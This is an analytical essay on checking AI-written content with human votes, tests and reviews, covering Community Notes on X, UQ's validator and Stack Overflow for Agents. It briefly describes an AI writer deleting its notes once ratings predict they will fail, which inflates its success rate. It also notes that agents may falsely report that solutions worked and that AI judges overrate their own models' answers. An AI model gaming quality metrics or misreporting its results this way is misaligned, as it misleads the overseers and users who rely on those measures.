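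X supplies AI writers with posts that users have flagged, such as by requesting a note or asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. It limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on the share of the writer's recent notes that X showed minus the share that raters rejected. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. Raters see a label on each AI note.

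### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the bridging algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for numbers that predict these ratings as closely as possible with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u, the rater's intercept, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's factor, f_u, describes the rater's viewpoint, and f_n describes the viewpoint a note appeals to. The algorithm infers these factors from which raters have agreed with each other in the past, without any information about their politics. On X, the factors closely follow political leaning, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters and positive ones for right-leaning raters.

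The remaining number, i_n, is the note's intercept, which serves as its score. If raters on one side like a note and those on the other don't, the product f_u × f_n accounts for the difference. The intercept measures the approval left over after allowing for raters' generosity and viewpoint. To be shown, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and enough ratings.

Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty have a factor of −1 (the left), ten have +1 (the right), and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. Each note gets 32 "helpful" ratings and 8 "not helpful", so they would tie in an ordinary vote. The first note gets its "helpful" ratings from all 30 people on the left but only 2 of the 10 on the right. The second gets them from 24 of the 30 and 8 of the 10, which is 80% of each side.

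An intercept of 0.4 and a factor of −0.4 fit the first note exactly. They predict 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1 for people on the left and 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 for people on the right. An intercept of 0.6 and a factor of 0 fit the second note, predicting 0.8 for everyone. Both notes have 80% approval, but the cross-partisan one has a higher intercept.

The algorithm also penalises numbers that are far from zero, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. In the example, this lowers the two scores to about 0.32 and 0.46, so X would show only the second note. The penalty has most effect when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that

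score = r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is how far they exceed, on average, what the rest of the formula predicts. It is as if every note started with nine ratings that add nothing to its score. A note with r = 0.6 scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 18.

This keeps X from showing a note just because a few of its author's friends liked it, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. Notes that X neither shows nor rejects have the status "Needs More Ratings". Laprevotte examined 529,847 of these notes that met every main condition except the required score. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them, so this status is weak evidence against a note.

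The second note in the example would still score 0.46 if it were a mistake that convinced 80% of each side.

### One AI writer and human writers on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The AI writer declined 36% of the posts it received, mostly because it classified them as unlikely to mislead anyone. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts, and the two sets received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

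X showed 13.07% of the AI-written notes and 18.02% of the human-written ones. Raters also rejected a smaller share of the AI notes, 1.12% compared with 4.13%, so a larger share of them stayed undecided.

Human writers could write about a post as soon as they saw it, whereas X passed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the median human note collected 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Under Laprevotte's formula, if r is 0.55 for two notes, the one with 51 ratings scores 0.47, which is high enough to be shown, while the one with 22 scores 0.39, which is too low.

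Li and Bakker therefore also compared the individual ratings, which this penalty doesn't affect. Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes on average:

| Raters | AI notes, average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

The researchers estimated the advantage among centrist raters at about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between notes. The estimate was almost the same when they used only the 814 posts with both kinds of note.

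Different people may have rated the AI and human notes, so Li and Bakker reran the scoring algorithm using only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. After they adjusted for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is small but statistically significant. Only about 2% of each kind would have been shown, because each note had about eight of these ratings, and with so few, the algorithm's penalty cuts a score roughly in half.

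The most direct comparison also suggests a small advantage for AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the better rating in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. Even in this comparison, what raters learned from the first note may have affected how they judged the second.

Two further checks suggest that the head start explains most of the gap in shown notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. However, a note may collect many of its ratings after X shows it, so this cut-off may favour notes that had already succeeded. The second check used only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6% of these 190 AI notes and 22.8% of the 215 human ones. The AI writer was therefore about as successful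 as people when it started at about the same time, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference either way.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes, and called the notes argumentative or biased in 15.4% of unfavourable ratings, compared with 22.3% for human notes. Their main complaint about AI notes, which sometimes corrected jokes, was that the note wasn't needed (36.6% of unfavourable ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes).

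Raters ticked "incorrect" in 24.0% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of unfavourable ratings of human notes. Because AI notes received fewer unfavourable ratings, raters probably called them incorrect a little less often overall. The AI writer's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from tone and sourcing, and there is little sign that raters found its facts much more reliable.

### Seven months of AI notes

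R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every AI writer that submitted notes through X's official system from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes, whereas Li and Bakker found the opposite.

The R Street Institute, an American policy institute, also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes shown among those that X had either shown or rejected. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. The institute treats this rate as a better measure of quality because it doesn't count a note as a failure when too few people have looked at it.

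Only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict, and these may differ from the rest. The institute projected that if raters judged 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would show about 6,193 of them. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones raters chose to judge, but raters may have skipped some because they saw no need for a note.

AI notes also appeared to make better use of raters' time. X showed one AI note for every 304 ratings of AI notes, compared with one human note for every 908 ratings of human notes. About two-thirds of this threefold difference comes from X showing a larger share of AI notes than of human notes. The rest comes from AI notes receiving fewer ratings each, an average of about 55 compared with 81. They may have received fewer because raters agreed on them, or because they arrived later or appeared on less popular posts.

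Columbia Journalism Review's earlier *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) examined eight AI accounts in the first two months and reported that raters judged their notes helpful about as often as human ones, though success varied considerably between AI accounts. The article gives no percentages, so its result is hard to compare with R Street Institute's finding that AI notes had a higher verdict success rate in every month. The two may be compatible if the article's comparison is based on individual ratings, because R Street Institute also found that these favoured AI notes only modestly.

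### Why AI writers trail in one study and lead in another

The studies differ in which notes they count, which posts the notes are about and how many people saw them.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all notes on the AI writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Li and Bakker, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
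| R Street Institute, all notes on the platform | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute, shown and rejected notes only | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. X showed 8.9% of human notes across the platform but 18.0% of those on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer had chosen. Many users had already flagged these posts, so a note was more likely to be wanted and to attract raters. AI writers work almost entirely on posts of this kind, while people write about any post they like. If human notes are shown twice as often on flagged posts, the choice of posts could explain the whole gap R Street Institute found, without any difference in the notes themselves.

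A less important difference in the notes counted is that AI writers can submit a note only if they classify the post as misleading, whereas people did so for 82.4% of their notes. The human total also includes the rest, which mostly add context to accurate posts. Even if X had shown none of those, it would have shown 10.9% of the remaining human notes, still well below 18.0%.

X also soon cuts most of an AI writer's daily allowance if its notes fail, so unsuccessful AI writers contribute few notes to the average. Comparing AI writers with experienced human writers would therefore be fairer than comparing them with all human writers. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a larger share of its notes shown than 78% of the people who had written at least 30 notes, despite its later start.

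A writer can also improve its verdict success rate by withdrawing notes. Suppose an AI writer submits 100 notes, of which X will show 20, raters will reject 10, and 70 will stay undecided. Its verdict success rate will be 67%. If it sees the first bad ratings and deletes 8 of the 10 failing notes before they are rejected, the rate rises to 91%, although its writing is no better. By June 2026, the Community Notes team's own AI writer, called the Community Writer, was checking the ratings of its notes every minute and deleting those that a statistical model predicted would fail. This saves raters' time, but it means that a low rejection rate is no longer good evidence of the quality of the notes a writer submits.

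AI writers have since lost much of their timing disadvantage. The largest stream of posts that X now offers them includes posts flagged by only a few signals, and a tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. It wrote 41% of proposed notes that month and 52% of shown ones, according to Miller and colleagues. Early notes collect more ratings, so the timing confound that disadvantaged the AI writer in Li and Bakker's study may now favour AI writers.

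Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of posts with a shown note had no human note, while 30% had no AI note. They infer that people saw the AI note on the first group of posts and felt no need to write another. Some of those people may not have noticed the post. Either way, AI writers are reaching posts that people did not cover, but still miss many that people reach. For example, Li and Bakker's AI writer classified some posts as not needing a note, and X later showed a human note on 7.8% of them.

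### Whether shown notes are accurate

Li and Bakker, the R Street Institute, and Miller and colleagues all measured whether raters found AI-written notes helpful. Columbia Journalism Review checked some notes and found numerous errors, but did not estimate how common they were. None of these studies had independent fact-checkers verify a representative sample of the notes.

Raters stopped two of the AI notes with those errors. One said that an event in September 2025 had happened "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", apparently without accounting for his second term, and the other called Trump a private citizen while he was president.

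Raters also never approved an AI note claiming that a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 dated from 2017. The BBC and the fact-checking company NewsGuard confirmed that the video was genuine. But raters can see notes that have not yet been approved, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. Even if raters never approve a wrong answer, it can still spread when thousands of people can see it while they vote.

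The strongest evidence that shown notes are accurate comes from notes written by people, before AI writers were introduced. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of those examined were entirely accurate. Medical professionals checked the notes, according to Laprevotte, so the figure measures accuracy rather than popularity. But the subject has plenty of authoritative sources, and the study can't show how much of the accuracy was due to the voting.

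*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a broader range of posts but uses a less reliable judge, Grok. It compares Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok to check with what Community Notes did. Where someone had written a note flagging the post as misleading, X showed such a note on 27.5% of the posts Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. If Grok was right, the false posts among these were nearly twice as likely as the true ones to be shown with such a note.

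This filter helps modestly. If 70% of the flagged posts were false, for example, about 81% of the posts with a shown note would be false. Individual ratings separated false posts from true ones even less. Raters marked notes on false posts helpful 54.7% of the time and notes on true posts 47.8% of the time, a gap of about seven points. These rates would be the values of a and b in the filter model if every note on a false post were right and every note on a true post were wrong.

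However, some notes on true posts are right. Of the shown notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so raters may be better judges than these figures suggest. Grok can also be wrong, and it is especially unreliable for checking AI notes because the Community Writer runs on versions of Grok. If Grok misinterprets a source when writing a note, it may well make the same mistake when checking the post.

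Health notes give more reason for caution. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) checked notes for relevance, then correctness, then helpfulness. Among notes that people had rated helpful, its framework's results differed from their ratings on relevance in 11.7% of cases and on correctness in 14.0%. The framework was AI-assisted, so not all of these differences are mistakes by raters. The paper also examined 89 notes that people had rated helpful but the framework had classed as relevant but incorrect. Some made claims that their sources didn't support, some distorted their sources, and some drew conclusions broader than the evidence allowed.

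Raters praise AI notes for their neutral tone and links to respected news organisations, but neither reveals mistakes like these. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes cited more links than human notes, an average of 1.51 compared with 1.23, and the linked sites had better reputations for accuracy. That is some reason to expect the notes to be accurate too, although a note can misreport a good source.

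In the same study, human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but the number of links made almost no difference among AI notes, possibly because nearly all of them already had at least one. This offers some reassurance that raters weren't just counting links.

*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) analyzed 41,129 notes and found that longer, more positive and more simply worded notes received a larger share of helpful ratings, while notes on political posts received a smaller share. Helpfulness ratings therefore vary with tone and subject, neither of which makes a note more accurate.

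Raters can also reject a note for reasons other than inaccuracy. R Street Institute describes AI notes that were factually correct but rejected for missing the point. In one case, the note was about a public figure's presence at a security conference in Germany, while the post was about what had been said there. Raters had good reason to reject it, but a study that counted every rejected note as inaccurate would underestimate the accuracy of AI writers.

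Rejection is more worrying when a note is both correct and needed. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a rumour that one candidate had received no votes in an update to the count. County records refuted the rumour and the US Attorney in Los Angeles publicly called it false, but Community Notes still struggled to correct it. The case shows how hard the bridging rule can be to satisfy when one side wants to believe a claim, even if anyone can look up the answer.

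X's data is public, so its notes could be checked independently, which wasn't possible with Answer Assistant's private drafts. Fact-checkers could verify a random sample of AI and human notes of any status, without seeing who wrote them or how they were rated. They could also judge separately whether each post needed a note. The main obstacle is the cost of fact-checking.

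## Platforms that add tests and expert review to votes

X shows a note once enough raters approve of it, whether or not any of them checked its claims. Some platforms built around AI answers collect stronger evidence than approval. On UQ, a research site at Stanford University, reviewers judge whether an answer is correct and state how confident they are. On Stack Overflow for Agents, people and AI agents who have tried a solution report whether it worked. Evorus, an older system, relied on votes alone, and its results show why a platform might want evidence beyond votes.

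### Evorus and the popularity of stock phrases

*Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) describes an assistant that people could message through Google Hangouts. When a conversation began, the system recruited up to five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers and several chatbots proposed replies, each labelled as a worker's or a chatbot's, and the workers voted on them. An automatic voter trained on past votes could also upvote the workers' replies, but not the chatbots'.

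Evorus counted each up-vote as 1 and each down-vote as −0.5. It sent a reply as soon as the reply's total reached 0.4 times the number of active workers. With five active workers, the total had to reach 2, so two up-votes were enough if they arrived before any down-vote.

This low threshold kept the conversation moving while the user waited, but it was a weak filter. If each worker approves 40% of wrong replies, at least two out of five will approve a given wrong reply 66% of the time, while three or more will approve it only 32% of the time.

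Between March and September 2017, 80 people held 281 conversations with Evorus. In the first phase, chatbots supplied 12.4% of the replies users received. Compared with a period when the researchers turned off all automation, human up-votes per reply fell by 14% and the cost per message fell from $0.21 to $0.14.

Other workers then rated a sample of about 100 conversations. On five-point scales, those with automatic replies scored slightly higher for satisfaction and comfort, but 0.3 points lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for responsiveness. Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not made the conversations worse. The sample is too small to establish that, and none of the four ratings measured accuracy. In one conversation, a user asked about the features of the new iPhone and received the reply "There is no iPhone 7."

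The chatbot with the highest acceptance rate in the first phase picked stock phrases, such as "Thanks", at random. Workers accepted 41.7% of its replies, compared with between 31% and 33% for the other three chatbots, which tried to respond to the user. Stock phrases are rarely wrong, so workers had little reason to reject them.

In the second phase, a chatbot's reply needed two human up-votes instead of one, and a chatbot that reused replies from similar past conversations took the lead. The researchers also changed how the system chose chatbots, so the stricter rule may not be the reason. Still, a platform that compares AI writers by approval rate could favour the one that takes the fewest risks.

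### UQ's three-stage validator

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Simple rules about age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916. AI models then removed questions that were vague, easy or without an objective answer, and human reviewers chose the final 500 from the remaining 7,685. Answer Assistant also worked on old, unanswered questions, but with less filtering, so its questions probably included more that nobody could have answered.

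Since nobody has an answer key, a validator made up of AI models screens each candidate answer before people review it. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the answer, infers what question the answer seems to address, and compares that with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The validator repeats each check three times, and an answer must pass every time.

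Nie and colleagues tested the validator on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult exam questions with known answers. The best version used two AI models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required both to approve an answer. Only 40% of the answers it approved were right, and it approved 24.6% of all the right answers. These percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that the validator approved 16 of those along with 24 wrong ones.

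The precision was only 40% largely because just 13% of the answers were right to begin with. About 25% of the right answers were approved (a in the filter model), compared with 5.5% of the wrong ones (b), so an approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. If half of the answers had been right, the same rates would have given a precision of 82%.

The validator's overall accuracy of 85.4% is a less useful figure, because rejecting all 500 answers would have scored 87%.

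AI models varied widely in their results when simply asked whether an answer was correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved 91% of the right answers and about 89% of the wrong ones, so its approval barely distinguished between them. o3 did better, approving 78% of the right answers and about 45% of the wrong ones. Models also tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer, but the three-stage process greatly reduced this bias.

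Making the process stricter did not reliably help. When the researchers ran it on o3 alone and repeated each check five times instead of three, the share of right answers approved fell from 34% to 25%. Precision also fell, from 31% to 26%, because approvals of right answers dropped by a larger proportion than approvals of wrong ones.

A validator can be most useful as a first filter for human reviewers. A reviewer who approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would, after reading all 500 answers in the test, approve about 59 right ones and 44 wrong ones, a precision of 57%. If the same reviewer read only the 40 answers that passed the validator, they would approve about 14 right ones and 2 wrong ones, a precision of 86%, for less than a tenth of the work. However, the validator has already discarded 49 of the 65 right answers. The calculation assumes that the validator and the reviewer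 make unrelated mistakes.

High agreement between validators and people can hide poor performance. On 25 UQ questions, human reviewers agreed with the validator on 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, mostly because both rejected nearly everything. The validator passed three of the answers, and only one of those was right.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI validators checked grammar tests for faulty items. The validators nearly always agreed with the tests' labels, which were mostly right, and missed many faults. On the main dataset, six of the seven validators scored lower than a single human judge on a measure that combines precision with the share of faults found.

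### What UQ's human reviewers found

Reviewers on UQ rate an answer's correctness and their own confidence, as academic peer reviewers do, and other users can read the reviews. Readers can therefore tell "probably wrong, but this isn't my field" from "certainly wrong, because the second step fails", which they couldn't do from down-votes alone. The site also invites the people who originally asked the questions, and many of them helped check answers for the paper.

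By September 2025, AI models had produced at least one passing answer to 144 of the 500 questions. People had checked 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10, six of them in mathematics. A common fault was citing references that don't exist. The three-stage AI validator missed these because its models did not specialise in searching the web, but a reviewer could catch them by looking up the references.

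Ten out of 91 is 11%, far below the 40% in the test. The unsolved questions were probably harder. If only 3% of the AI answers were right before screening, a validator with the same a and b would have a precision of about 12%. Nie and colleagues also note that proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right, so the checked answers lean towards wrong ones. A larger share of the unchecked answers may be correct.

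UQ's live site still lists 10 solved questions. According to its *About Unsolved Questions* page, nine AI models have taken part, and 281 of their answers have passed the validator. GPT-5 has the most, with 88, but UQ's *GPT-5* page shows no solved questions. The site's totals don't separate answers that people have rejected from those still awaiting review, so the 88 are not necessarily all wrong.

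For the other models, the paper's figures show that people had reviewed 106 of 193 passing answers by September 2025. If nobody has reviewed any since, 175 of the 281 passing answers still need review.

All nine models date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the ranking is a poor guide to what AI can solve now. A newer model would presumably submit more correct answers, but the site could credit them only after someone checked them.

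### Reports of use on Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow for Agents opened as a beta in June 2026. It serves AI coding agents, which write and run code on a person's behalf. An agent with a problem searches the site first. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post for others. The post may be a "Today I Learned" entry about a fix or a hazard, or a "Blueprint" describing a reusable design. An agent can also post a question about a problem it could not solve.

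InfoQ (2026) reports that publication requires human review and approval. Stack Overflow's launch announcement describes a file with instructions for the agent to show its draft to its human operator before publishing. This rule works only if the agent follows it and the operator reads the draft.

The operator has often just seen the fix work, so their review is informed but not independent. Alex Lato, the company's vice president of product, explains in Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* that every agent's posts, votes and verifications count towards its owner's reputation. This gives owners a reason to read what their agents write.

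The main check comes after publication. According to goncalovelosa's *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a user or agent who tries a solution can report that it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. The site gives these reports more weight than votes.

A report of use carries more information than a vote because the solution has had a chance to fail. In the main example from the theory, an up-vote doubles the odds that an answer is right. If a right solution works for 95% of those who try it, and a wrong one seems to work for 10%, a report of success multiplies the odds by 9.5. A report of failure divides them by 18. For an answer that starts with a 70% chance of being right, the difference is large:

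| New evidence | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One up-vote | 82% |
| One report that it worked | 96% |
| One down-vote | 44% |
| One report that it did not work | 11% |

This advantage depends on honest and accurate reports. As goncalovelosa points out, an agent can believe it has succeeded when it hasn't. If agents reported success in 30% of the cases where a solution had failed, a favourable report would raise the chance only to 86%, barely more than an up-vote does. The site could reduce this problem by asking agents to include the output of an automated test with each report.

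Reports also come from different computers and projects, so they should share fewer errors than the judgments of people reading the same text. If a fault appears in one project out of ten, a single trial will probably miss it, but 20 independent trials have an 88% chance of exposing it. A recent report of failure can also show that a solution has stopped working since people voted for it.

Other faults could go undetected no matter how many reports come in. Docker and Razer might both have reported that the faulty identifier code worked as written, because the fault appeared only when someone ran the two products on the same computer. Insecure login code would probably get good reports too.

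Stack Overflow sets its highest standard for blueprints because one bad design can mislead every agent building that kind of system, yet such a design may not fail for months.

This site awards reputation for verifying solutions, not for writing them. Reviewers get the credit that Answer Assistant did not offer, but the reward may tempt some owners to let their agents report on solutions without trying them.

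Stack Overflow does not appear to have published how many reports the site has received or how often its solutions worked. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that new agents were eventually created at as much as ten times the earlier rate, helped by a ChatGPT plugin. It gives no starting number, and more sign-ups would not show that the answers are good.

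In December 2026, PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* noted that agents use the "Today I Learned" posts and Blueprints more than questions and answers. Much of the content the site has to verify therefore differs from the competing answers on an ordinary question page.

The company's established users disliked this product as well. The announcement on Stack Overflow's discussion site had a score of −48 when goncalovelosa wrote about it, and all 12 replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company would make money from the product. Most of these complaints were about the company's business and its rules, so they don't show whether reports of use catch errors.

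### Agents voting for agents

On AgentPanel, a forum where AI agents discuss scientific questions, people write and vote little. By August 2026, the site's 284 human users had written 93 of its 208,786 answers and comments. *AgentPanel* mentions roughly 53,000 up-votes, which seem to be the 53,906 "favourites" in its detailed data. The data also lists 23,394 "likes" on answers. People gave 24 of the favourites and 75 of the likes. The site's 467 agents gave nearly all the rest.

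The up-votes therefore show which answers the agents preferred, but almost nothing about what people thought. They are also less independent than the number of agents suggests. The agents run on a much smaller number of AI models (more than 20), so many votes may repeat one model's judgement. If these models overrate their own work, as the models in the UQ tests did, agents may also favour answers from the model they run on.

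The paper offers some evidence that better answers get more votes. Answers with at least three up-votes and favourites combined scored higher for originality, feasibility and clarity than answers with fewer. But AI models cast the votes and, under the test's standard procedure, also give these scores, so the result may only show that AI voters and AI judges favour similar answers.

Correctness is also hard to define here because many of the answers are untested research ideas. An idea can be original, clear and apparently feasible and still fail in the laboratory. The paper describes the ideas as speculative and in need of expert validation.

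The votes may still help people find valuable content. Twenty researchers who asked their own questions on the site rated votes and similar signals an average of 6 out of 7 for usefulness in doing this. Comparing the votes with the results of any experiments that followed could show whether they identify good science.

### What each check can catch

Each of these checks exposes a different kind of error. Mathematics and some software also allow a stronger one, a computer-checked proof.

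| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Mistakes that many readers notice | Convincing mistakes |
| Report of use | Solutions that fail when someone tries them | Rare failures and security holes |
| Reasoned review | Gaps in an argument, invented references | Mistakes outside the reviewer's expertise |
| Computer-checked proof | Any invalid step | A proof of the wrong statement |

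Nie and colleagues name Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, as an example of a stronger validator for particular fields. A user writes both the claim and its proof in Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, however fluent or popular the answer is. But Nie and colleagues left such tools out of UQ's validator because they wanted methods that work across subjects, and no proof could settle most of UQ's questions about history or science fiction.

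Automated tests check a solution more rigorously than simply trying it, but they don't prove it correct. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) points out that a test checks the same condition every time, unaffected by fatigue or haste. A complete formal description of a program's intended behavior takes a lot of work to write, but with only a rough description, someone has to judge repeatedly whether the result meets the goal.

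In the earlier example of the copied table, readers up-voted Python's ordinary copying command because they recognised it. The asker, who had tested it only by adding a row, could honestly have reported that it worked. A reviewer who had to explain why the answer was right would have been more likely to notice that the copy shared its rows with the original.

Even a proof could have missed the mistake if it showed only that the copy starts with the same contents as the original, which is also true of the copy the wrong answer produces. The asker needed a guarantee that later changes to the copy would not affect the original. Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove this about the ordinary copy command, but someone would first have had to realise that this was the statement to prove.

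## Whether there are enough people to do the voting

Votes, reviews and reports of use all take people's time, and AI systems can write candidate answers much faster than people can judge them. The public data from Community Notes are the best evidence of how the balance between AI writing and human judging is changing.

### A few AI accounts and many volunteers

In November 2025 the most prolific writer on Community Notes was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle. It had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, and X had shown 174 of them (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). The human writer with the most shown notes over the same period had 105. Indicator reported that AI accounts wrote about 11% of shown notes that December and 18% in early January, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026.

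There are fewer than eight independent writers. The Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs, uses several accounts and produced 52% of shown notes in June, according to Miller and colleagues. A single flaw in its models or instructions could affect about half of the notes that X's users see. Few outside developers have joined. By the time of the paper, 65 AI accounts had started the required trial, 32 of them had since published notes, and 19 of those were still active.

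Human work is concentrated too, though less so. In 2024, before AI writers joined, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of shown notes, according to Indicator. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. If that tenth of raters stopped rating, the programme would lose more than half of its votes.

At first, AI notes did not appear to displace human ones. People wrote 59,880 notes in September 2025 and 69,401 in February 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes to 8,109, according to the R Street Institute. The institute counted 54,433 human notes in March, but its data end about three weeks into the month.

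The later evidence is less reassuring. Miller and colleagues report that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If people had produced as many shown notes as before, AI would account for 46% of the new total. The Community Writer's 52% share in June implies that shown notes from everyone else fell by about 11%. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months. It also doesn't prove that people wrote less, since a human note may fail to attract ratings if an AI note is already there.

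### Notes that never get enough ratings

About 40,000 people write Community Notes on X in a typical month, and about 605,000 write or rate them, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026). The R Street Institute counted 33.6 million ratings of notes over seven months. At its assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, that is 840,000 hours, or the work of about 720 people rating notes full time for those seven months.

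The ratings average 79 per note, far above the roughly ten that a note needs before X can show it. Yet 87.1% of the notes written since the start of 2024 have the status "Needs More Ratings". In June 2026, 54% of notes with that status had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. If this proportion held for the whole period, about 47% of all notes never had enough ratings to be shown.

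The average is misleading because some notes attract hundreds of raters and many attract almost none. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compared human notes, AI notes and "collaborative" notes, which an AI system starts at a top contributor's request and other people help to refine:

| Type of note | Average number of raters | Median number of raters | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
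| Human | 75.6 | 23 | 9.0% |
| AI | 33.1 | 12 | 14.1% |
| Collaborative | 25.7 | 5 | 1.8% |

The shortage of votes has as much to do with where people vote as with how many votes they cast. For example, of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note, so people were working on neglected posts, where few raters were around to judge the notes.

More ratings would not get every note approved. The R Street Institute examined 22,499 AI notes that still needed more ratings and classed only 7,040 as short of raters. A filter had held back the rest because their support came mainly from one side. Those notes need approval from people who have so far withheld it, and adding raters may not change that.

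Raters also seem to avoid hard work. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) as finding that people are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute. Votes are therefore scarcer on claims where mistakes are harder to spot. On these claims, raters complained more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect. The paper suggests that the evidence on such claims tends to be incomplete. Another possible reason is that raters can notice an omission without checking any facts.

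The backlog predates AI note writers, though they have since added to it. X showed 9.5% of English-language notes in 2023 but only 4.9% in early 2025, according to a study described in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025). The most prolific English-language contributor was an apparently automated account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which X showed 3.1%.

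### Whether a shown note keeps people contributing

Li and colleagues warned that human writers might lose interest once AI could do the job, but many were already leaving. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Most of this decline came before the first AI writer started in September 2025. The number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% as the programme contracted in 2025, though the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%, according to Indicator.

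One possible explanation is that people give up when X doesn't show their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Luck largely determines which side these notes fall on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

About 69% of newcomers whose notes fell just short of being shown wrote another note. Having a first note shown raised that figure by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be large or absent. An earlier version of the study reported a 5% increase and treated it as support for the explanation, but the revised analysis is inconclusive.

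When X briefly stopped displaying notes to ordinary users in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, although some of those who continued may not have noticed the outage. People evidently have reasons to write notes besides reaching ordinary users, such as correcting political opponents. Neither this result nor the previous one shows what keeps people rating notes, which matters more for a vote filter.

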